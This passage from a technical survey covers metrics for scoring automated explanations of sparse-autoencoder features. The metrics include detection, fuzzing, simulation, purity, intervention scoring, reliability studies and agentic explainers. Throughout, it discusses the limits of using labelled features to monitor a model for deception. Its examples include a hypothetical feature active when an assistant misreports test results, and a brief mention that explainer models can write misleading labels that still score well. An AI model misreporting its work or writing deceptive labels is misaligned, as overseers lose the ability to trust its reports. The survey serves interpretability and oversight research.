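where $C$ is the set of test excerpts, $y(c)$ is 1 if the feature is active anywhere in excerpt $c$, and $\hat y(c)$ is the scorer's answer. This is just the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, guessing gives 0.5.

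Papers use the name "detection" for different tests. Paulo and colleagues use 100 active excerpts of all strengths and 100 inactive ones. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) use the ten strongest excerpts and ten random inactive ones, and report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen active excerpt ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. They also find that scores can change a lot with choices such as which excerpts are drawn. So a detection score of 0.8 in one paper may not be comparable with 0.8 in another.

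Fuzzing is the same kind of test at the level of tokens. Each excerpt has some tokens in brackets, and the scorer judges whether all of them fit the explanation. In some excerpts the brackets mark the tokens on which the feature is active, and in others they mark tokens on which it isn't. One worked example in the prompt uses an explanation about positions in American football. An excerpt with "tight end" in brackets counts as correct, but one with both "defensive" and "to the" in brackets counts as wrong, because "to the" has nothing to do with football. The score is again the share of correct answers.

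### When fuzzing is high and detection is low

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B is explained as responding to verbs that "link a subject to additional information", often in formal or descriptive writing. The explanation scores 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The feature is active on "is needed" in a sentence beginning "This is needed because". In fuzzing, those words are in brackets, and they clearly fit the explanation. Detection has no brackets, and almost any English excerpt contains a verb that links a subject to something, so the explanation gives little help in deciding which excerpts are active. The scorer classified the sentence with "is needed" as inactive, and classified as active an inactive sentence in which a neuroscientist "calls the research" a tour de force.

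A gap like this means the explanation identifies the right kind of token but not the contexts where the feature is active. This failure is likely for any feature that depends on context, including features related to deception. The opposite pattern, a high detection score and a low fuzzing score, would suggest the explanation identifies the right topic but not the right tokens.

Fuzzing can also miss problems that simulation reveals. The explanation for another feature in the same layer describes web links that contain query parameters. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing, because a marked link is easy to tell from a marked non-link, but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer has to work out which parts of a long link are active.

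### Two cheaper scores

Surprisal scoring needs no answers from the scorer at all. A good explanation should make an active excerpt easier to predict, in the way that knowing a text is about banking makes the word "deposit" less surprising. For an excerpt $x$ and explanation $z$, Paulo and colleagues compute

$$\log p(x\mid z) - \log p(x\mid \tilde z),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to the excerpt after reading the explanation, and $\tilde z$ is a fixed dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". If the real explanation raises the log-probability from −80 to −72, the value is 8. The score is the AUC of these values, so it is high if they tend to be larger for active excerpts than for inactive ones.

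Embedding scoring works like a search engine. A model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each excerpt into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists is the prediction. The score is again an AUC. Using a model with 7 billion parameters instead didn't improve the results much.

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on 800 explanations. They also had people rate from 1 to 4 how well 81 explanations fit particular excerpts. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two methods put the explanations in the same order. The costs are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding.

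| Score | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings, and fuzzing takes much less compute than simulation. But the raters judged whether the explanation fit the active text they were shown, so their ratings measure recall and can't show whether the explanation would also fit a lot of inactive text. Paulo and colleagues suggest using fuzzing and detection together, and embedding for quick sorting.

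### Purity and clarity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced a score called purity, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are exclusive to the concept in its description. A language model rates excerpts from ordinary text as 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers drop the 1s, rank the remaining excerpts by the feature's activation, and compute the average precision:

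$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j.$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of excerpts above cut-off $j$ that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all excerpts with the concept that are above it. (These are again called precision and recall, but the roles are reversed. In detection the explanation predicts the feature, while here the feature predicts the concept.)

Suppose three of five excerpts, ranked by how strongly they activate the feature, mention a month. If those three rank first, second and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is the average, 0.92. If they rank second, third and fourth, purity falls to 0.64. Low purity means the feature is also strongly active on something the description leaves out, which is typical of a polysemantic feature.

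High purity is compatible with a description that is much too broad. One of the features that Puri and colleagues studied responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Nearly everything that activates the feature strongly does contain a belt, so purity is high. They catch this error with a second score, clarity. A language model writes new text from the description alone, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on that text with its activations on random text:

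$$\text{clarity} = |\,2P - 1\,|,$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs in which the new text activates the feature more strongly. Someone who writes about belts will mostly write about clothing, which leaves this feature inactive, so clarity is low. (A third score, responsiveness, applies the same formula to the rated excerpts from ordinary text.) EleutherAI had tried a similar test in 2024, with a model writing ten examples for each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the examples didn't activate the feature.

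Choosing explanations by their simulation score doesn't fix these problems. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B that had the best simulation scores. These descriptions were only marginally better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity.

### Why rare features are a problem

A balanced test has as many active excerpts as inactive ones, but ordinary text is far from balanced. Suppose a scorer using an explanation correctly flags 90% of active excerpts and wrongly flags 5% of inactive ones. The table shows the results on a balanced test and on a million excerpts of ordinary text where one excerpt in 10,000 is active.

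| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active excerpts | 100 | 100 |
| Inactive excerpts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 49,995 |
| Precision | 95% | 0.2% |

The scorer is equally good in both columns. In general, if a share $\pi$ of excerpts is active, and the scorer flags a share $t$ of the active ones and a share $f$ of the inactive ones,

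$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the flagged excerpts to be active at $\pi$ = 1/10,000, the scorer could wrongly flag only about one inactive excerpt in 11,000. A test with 100 inactive excerpts can't measure a rate that low. An explanation that wrongly covers 1% of inactive text has a 37% chance of causing no errors on those 100 excerpts, even though its precision on ordinary text would be below 1%.

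Some measures penalise an over-broad explanation less than others. Suppose an explanation covers every active excerpt and an equal number of inactive ones, giving it a precision of 50%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, drops from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive excerpts, drops only from 1 to 0.99995 if the feature is active in one excerpt in 10,000. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. For units active on more than 10% of inputs, nearly all of their 18 measures penalised an over-broad explanation. As units became rarer, balanced accuracy and AUC stopped doing so, while F1 and correlation over the full sample still did. F1 and correlation help only if the sample contains enough inactive text, and rare features require a great deal of it.

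The problem is worse for rare behaviour, because the inactive excerpts that matter most are also rare. Suppose a feature is labelled "statements about software tests" but is active only when an assistant misreports a test result. The label fits all the active excerpts, and the scorer rejects nearly all the inactive ones, which are drawn at random and are about recipes, football or tax law. Detection would therefore give this label a score close to 1. Yet most statements about software tests are honest, and the feature is inactive on all of those. Only honest test reports among the inactive excerpts could show that the label leaves out misreporting, and a random sample will seldom contain any.

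Some evidence suggests that labels are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned feature descriptions into search patterns, which the researchers compared with the real activations. About half of the descriptions were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. An example of a description that is too broad would be one that says a feature is active on "Tom" when it is active on "Tom" only after "Hello".

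One remedy is to choose harder inactive excerpts. EleutherAI tried taking them from features whose directions are similar to that of the feature being tested. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) extends this idea with a method called discrimination scoring. For each feature, the method finds the other features whose activity overlaps with it most. It then pairs excerpts for the feature with excerpts for these neighbours, and a judge model rates how well the explanation fits each excerpt. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own excerpt gets the higher rating. A correction that needs less compute divides the detection score by the number of features that have the same explanation, so a label that scores 0.9 but is shared by three features gets 0.3.

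Neither correction would necessarily help with the software example. If the SAE has no separate feature for honest test reports, those reports won't turn up among the neighbours. Someone would have to suspect that honesty matters and collect honest reports.

### Scoring the effect on the output

Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests an explanation of what a feature does. The explanation comes from different evidence, namely the tokens that become more likely when the researchers raise the feature. To score it, they take 30 prompts, each cut off at the first token on which the feature is active. The subject model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature raised. A second model then reads the continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record how probable it finds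 the explanation as the next words. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,[\log p(z\mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[\log p(z\mid g)]\,\Big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $z$ the explanation, $i$ a continuation with the feature raised and $g$ a normal one. If the log-probability of "reputation" is −9 after normal text and −6 after altered text, $S$ is 3, which means that the explanation has become about 20 times as likely.

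A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look easy to explain, because the model writes the same few words regardless of the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they define as the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. At equal strength, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a random one. Features with low fuzzing scores also tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, as one would expect if some of them are output features.

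Puri and colleagues have a simpler version, called faithfulness. They multiply the feature's activation by a range of factors, and a language model judges which of the resulting texts contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share of texts with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share that any factor produces, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

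A rise from 5% to 62% gives 0.57 / 0.95, or 0.6. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the same kind of measure in their output test, where a judge picks out the steered text from three sets.

### What a score can be evidence for

A reader could take the label "deception" on a feature to mean any of three things, and no single score tests all three.

| Claim | What it would mean here | Scores that test it |
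|---|---|---|
| Where the feature is active | It is active on text that involves deception | Simulation, detection, fuzzing, surprisal, embedding, purity, clarity |
| What it does to the output | Raising it makes the model write deceptively, or write about deception | Intervention scoring, faithfulness |
| What the model uses it for | The model relies on it when it deceives someone | None of these |

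Ablation scoring belongs in the first row, although it weights errors by their effect on the output.

Evidence for one claim only weakly supports the others. For example, raising a feature far above its normal level shows what it can make the model write, which may differ from what the feature does at ordinary levels. Effect scores are also harder to trust for an explanation like "deception", because a judge model that reads a few words of steered output can tell whether they mention lying, but usually not whether they are a lie.

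Huang and colleagues draw a related distinction between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses, and they designed a test for use. Suppose the explanation of a neuron is "years". The researchers give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", to which it answers 2024. They then run it on the same sentence with 1998, record the neuron's activation, and copy that value into the run with 2023. If the model really reads the year from this neuron, its answer should change to 1999. This is a much stricter test than steering, because the inserted value is one that the model produced itself, and because the explanation predicts a particular new answer. (OpenAI's best-scoring explanations mostly failed it.)

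The test needs a task that the model performs reliably and whose answer depends on the concept. Such a task is easy to arrange when the concept is years. For deception, researchers would need a prompt on which the model reliably deceives and a closely matched one on which it is honest, and they would have to know which was which before looking at the feature.

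## How far the scores can be trusted

An explanation's score is useful if it is reliable (repeating the test gives about the same result) and valid (it measures what people take it to measure). Recent studies have found problems with both.

### Scoring the same feature again

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published a study of how much a feature's score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B (a Swiss multilingual model), and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Each experiment covered up to 267 features and varied one choice:

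- the corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub;
- the random draw: five draws of ten excerpts, each from the 100 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly;
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

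Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is how much features differ in their typical scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is how much a single feature's score changes between repetitions. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good, while they count anything below 0.5 as poor. At an ICC of zero, a feature that scores well in one run is no more likely than any other to score well in the next. Estimates of the ICC can also be slightly negative.

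In each cell below, the first value is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

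Rewording an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection score. Changing the corpus has a large effect, but this isn't always a fault in the scores, because a feature may behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. The scores were also unreliable between the Pile and C4, where this reason is less likely to apply because both are general collections of web text.

Simulation scores also vary with the random draw of excerpts. One feature in Pythia-160M got nearly the same explanation on all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the explanation barely changed, the difference must come from the excerpts used in the test. According to van der Ben and colleagues, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M,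 while the design of the SAE accounts for less than 7%. (The detailed breakdown in their appendix gives 50% and 2%.) Anyone comparing two SAE designs on a single draw could easily mistake this random variation for a difference in quality.

The 59% figure may be too high for simulation in general. The average simulation score over all features was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another, although with about 240 features, independent random choices should almost cancel out. The five draws also had similar averages on Apertus-8B and ranked in the same order. This suggests that something in the set-up affected all features in the same way, such as a shared random seed that picked excerpts at the same ranks of activation strength. The published prompt also calls for one number per text, whereas OpenAI's simulation needs one per token. The near-zero ICC is therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI's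 version of the score.

Detection scores show more clearly that an average can be stable while individual scores are not. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score was between 0.61 and 0.63 on all five draws, because some features' scores rose while others fell. But the top-ten lists from two different draws shared fewer than one feature on average. Two random lists of ten from this pool would share about 0.4 features on average. When only the wording changed, the lists shared about nine of the ten.

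A likely cause is that the test was short. With ten active and ten inactive excerpts, a single changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05, and the standard deviation of the scores across features was only about 0.05. Averaging over several draws would help. If one draw has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ independent draws has

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}.$$

For detection on Pythia-160M, five draws would raise the reliability from 0.18 to 0.52, and 14 would raise it to 0.75. On Apertus-8B, it would take about 40 draws to reach 0.75. Paulo and colleagues use 200 excerpts in their test, so it should be steadier, though van der Ben and colleagues did not try that version.

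The fuzzing results need similar caution because the scores in this study averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing, compared with a median of 0.76 in Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up. If nearly every feature scores about 0.5, the ICC has little difference between features to measure. The study shows that this implementation of fuzzing was unreliable, but others might do better.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the scoring on several draws and publish the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) or the overlap between lists of top features. Comparing the explanations themselves can't replace this, because very similar explanations can get very different scores. A stable average over hundreds of other features doesn't help someone who looks up a single feature labelled "deception", because they need that feature's own score to be reliable.

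### High scores for inaccurate explanations

Even a perfectly repeatable score could be a poor measure of accuracy. The 300 GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 all had scores of at least 0.8, but only moderate precision and recall. Within this group, the score was no guide to which explanations were accurate. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1. (Part of the reason may be that all 300 scores fell in a narrow range.)

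Many of the errors were on ordinary examples of the concept. One neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to colour words was active in a sentence about shades of violet and pink, but not on "magenta". Another, explained as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active in "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not in "She prepared herself for the interview".

The explanations were also often too vague to test strictly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". One explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might or might not include pasta, and the label "deception" is similarly vague.

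Huang and colleagues also applied their test of use, which copies activations from one run into another, to groups of neurons. They chose a few concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that together covered 27% of the explanations, and designed two tasks for each. In a task for locations, for example, the model had to complete "The capital of Canada is". Neurons selected by their explanations did about as well as random neurons, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons selected by measuring their activity on the relevant words did much better than both. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the explanations were little help in finding them.

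These results are about individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, so they don't settle how good explanations of SAE features are. But newer scores also miss some errors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether scores can detect an explanation that gets activation strengths the wrong way round. It constructed 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped the text causing strong activation with the text causing moderate activation. Yes/no scores were higher for the correct explanation in at most 22 of the 80 cases, which makes sense because both kinds of text activate the feature. A score based on predicting activation strength in bins, as OpenAI's is, was higher for the correct explanation in 67.

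Zhang and Wang's own method, which has the scorer rank three texts with low, medium and high activation, got all 80 right. They designed the test to expose the weakness that their method fixes, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks. The weakness is still real, and it could matter for a deception feature that is weakly active on any mention of lying and strongly active only when the model itself lies. A label that swapped the weak and strong cases could still do well on a yes/no test.

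They also applied their method to more than 600 SAEs. The quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation had a success rate of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give 16.7%. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it, but it means that an average that weights every feature equally slightly overstates how well the explanations cover what the SAE represents.

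A feature with an accurate label can still miss many of the cases the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how often it activates on new text generated to resemble text that activates it. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Spot checks confirmed that the new text resembled the original.

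About 6% of the best-explained features miss at least half of the similar cases. This might not matter much for browsing features out of curiosity, but it would matter for using one to monitor a model for deception. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 would miss four out of five similar cases, and the explanation score would not show this.

### Similar scores from random networks

If explanation scores measure how well researchers have uncovered what a model learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting networks' activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain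 and score 100 features from each SAE. They also tested the Pythia models with their original weights from before training.

In many settings, fuzzing scores for the random networks were similar to those for the trained ones, and in the largest model the results largely overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that a token such as "March" had no consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can give a low result.

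The random networks scored well largely because their features tended to be simple. A network with random weights still starts from the same list of numbers each time it reads "March", and later layers preserve some of that consistency. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active on "March" and little else, and the explanation "the word March" would get an excellent score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random networks.

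This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high average score as proof that an SAE has found what the model learned to compute. The explanations themselves may still be correct. As Heap and colleagues point out, a random network does perform a simple computation on its input, and the SAE might be capturing it accurately.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

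- in the first, the decoder directions are random and never change;
- in the second, they start out random and can move only a limited distance, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction;
- in the third, the encoder directions are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The restricted SAEs had an explanation score of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. Their scores were also close on two other standard tests: 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing specific facts.

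However, the restricted SAEs are less random than they sound. Explanation scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with a random decoder can still learn most of what the score measures. The limit of 0.8 is also quite loose, since it allows 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. That learned component could easily be enough to pick out a concept, because two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The results for SAEs with a random encoder are harder to explain in these ways.

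Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which fits the gaps Templeton and colleagues found for rare concepts.

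Other studies have found that explanation scores do pick up real differences:

- Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, with the gap narrowing as the models grew.
- Earlier work on transformers trained on chess games found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is a special case, because a rare word often has a distinct meaning of its own, whereas an important chess pattern needn't be rare.
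- *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated its scoring using only random text, without the strongest activations. Scores fell considerably, but the learned features still beat the baselines, especially in early layers.
- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for the neurons of a model designed to keep most of them inactive, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing would give 0.5.

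These findings are compatible with the results for random networks. The scores can distinguish units that respond to one recognisable thing from units that respond to many, but a unit of the first kind may not reflect anything the model learned. A feature active only on the word "lie" could appear in an untrained network, and the label "lying" would probably score well. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the model and measuring how abstract the features are. Both checks would help here, since a feature that tracked actual deception would have to be active on many different words.

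### Faults in the feature and faults in the label

When an explanation is wrong, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or the feature may have no clear pattern to describe. Steering can sometimes help show which. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of Llama 3.1 8B that the model o4-mini had labelled. One feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". The researchers suppressed the feature and gave Llama the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". Llama normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it used alternatives such as "casket". The feature's effect matched its activity, which showed that the feature responded to the letters "coff" and that the label was wrong.

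A feature in layer 18 had almost the same label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", and this one was accurate. The feature was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly in sentences more closely related to coffee. Increasing its activation changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A reader with only the two labels could not tell that this feature tracked a topic and the other a spelling.

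Ronge and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences. It was active on "exposure" in any context, including photography, and suppressing it affected both meanings. They also found several abstract features, including one for regret and sadness, whose labels fit both when the features were active and what steering them did. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the study can't show how common wrong labels are.

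*DECODE*, the November 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, presents a visual tool of the same name that helps researchers decide why an explanation failed. For each feature, the tool displays excerpts, explanations from three explainers, and three scores for each explanation. Three experts each spent about two hours using it on the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a small number of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

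| Category | Where the fault lies | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | No fault | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation: the excerpts have no coherent pattern | Feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Missed syntax: the explanations omit a shared spelling or word form | Explainer | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
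| Missed context: the explanations omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 731 | 243 | 590 |

All three experts attributed most failures to the features themselves, which a better SAE might fix but a better explainer would not. The coffee label that also covered coffins would count as missed syntax. Missed context, the category closest to the concern about deception, accounted for 1.5% to 4.5% of all features.

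The counts for missed context are weak evidence, because the experts put only two, three and two features in that category by hand and the classifier assigned the rest. To check the labels, one of the researchers judged 233 features again with help from a language model. Agreement with these judgements across the five categories, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' labels and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Kim and colleagues consider the results good enough to identify the main source of failure, but not to diagnose individual features.

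The study also shows that scores can be misleading when researchers use them alone. With the tool's default thresholds, a rule based mainly on scores recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of them.

Incoherent splitting is rare, but it can go unnoticed even when every label is accurate. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. An expert noticed the gap only when comparing the two features. A similar split could leave a correctly labelled deception feature inactive on some arbitrary set of lies.

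Agreement between explainers gives only limited protection against wrong labels, because different models can make the same mistake. Researchers have also shown that explainer models can write misleading labels that still score well, and Kim and colleagues cite this kind of risk as a reason to keep people involved.

Some features classed as noisy activation may also be useful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that output features, whose excerpts can look incoherent, might deserve their own category. The same could be true of features that depend on something earlier in the conversation. For example, if a feature were active whenever a model contradicted something it had read 2,000 tokens earlier, its excerpts might come from a software report, a sales pitch and a medical answer. An expert who saw only those excerpts would reasonably call the feature noisy.

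## Explainer models that run experiments

An explainer that gets a fixed set of excerpts can't test its explanation on new text. For the GPT-2 neuron that was active on "together" only after "get", one sentence with "together" in another phrase would have exposed the mistake. Several groups have since let the explainer write such sentences itself. It proposes an explanation, writes texts that should activate the feature and some that should not, runs the subject model on them, checks the activations and revises the explanation. Such an explainer is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses its next step and uses tools.

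An explanation is too broad if a text fits it but the feature stays inactive, and too narrow if a text falls outside it but activates the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, describe overly broad explanations as a general weakness of earlier automated methods.

### SAGE and NeuronScope

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent for SAE features in which GPT-5 plays every role. For each feature, it goes through these steps:

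1. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts with the strongest activations and writes four hypotheses about the feature. At least one has to predict what will leave the feature inactive.
2. It writes a short test text for each hypothesis.
3. The subject model processes the text, and the SAE returns the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, rewords it, or keeps it and tries another text.
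5. Once it has settled every hypothesis or run out of turns, it reviews the evidence and can ask for a few more tests. It then combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation, which can list several separate meanings.

Testing can make an explanation more precise. An explainer given only excerpts described one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on locks in computer code, SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed inactive, so the final explanation excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

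Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-pass method, using GPT-5 for both, on two measures. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation alone, that raise the feature's activation above half its recorded maximum. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on new excerpts with high, medium and low activations. The table shows averages over four layers of each model, with ten features per layer.

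| Subject model | Generative, single pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, single pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubles, while predictive accuracy rises much less. This is partly because the loop consists of writing sentences to activate the feature, which is what generative accuracy measures. An explanation can also be too narrow and still have high generative accuracy. If a feature is active on every word for a hot drink, "the word coffee" would get a perfect score.

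*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for neurons with several meanings. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly and splits them into single conditions. A clustering program then groups similar conditions, and one condition from each group becomes a separate explanation. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, three rambling descriptions of code and calculations became six explanations, including one for the "#" that starts a comment in Python and one for the "+" that marks an added line of code.

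GPT-4o then refines each explanation by writing eight new candidates based on the earlier versions and their simulation scores, and the system keeps the best one. Up to five rounds of refinement raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama.

That gain is relative to the same system without refinement, so it doesn't show that splitting the meanings helped. The refining step also gives GPT-4o only scores, so it has no activations to explain why one wording does better than another. The separate explanations don't always describe separate meanings. Choi and colleagues' method had described one neuron as responding to particular US towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, usually near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* replaced this with three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and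 any populated place in the world. The third includes the other two and would also cover Paris, so it may well be less accurate than the description it replaced.

### An agent against the standard pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) tested whether an agent could improve on Delphi, the standard pipeline that shows an explainer 40 short excerpts. They first checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B by hand, and 19 failed. To pass, an explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, hold for edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the output, and fit into one or two sentences.

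| Failure | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| An output feature described by its inputs | 7 | A feature that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, for a feature about the timing of formal events |

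The 38% failure rate depends on the researchers' own criteria and judgement, and three of the failures were only about readability. Without those three, nearly a third of the explanations were still wrong or missing something important.

They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, tools to address each kind of failure. It could request excerpts from any level of activation strength, look up the tokens a feature promotes, steer the subject model, score its own drafts and save notes. It could also test a hypothesis with texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs that differ in one element, and edge cases meant to break it. In one run, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone would activate a feature. It didn't, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

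For comparison, researchers experienced in interpretability wrote explanations by hand, using Neuronpedia to try prompts and steer the model. The three methods had these average scores on 27 features.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Overall | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
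| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(The summary at the top of the post gives 58% for the experts, next to overall averages for the other two. That is their detection score, and the comparable figure is 67.6%.)

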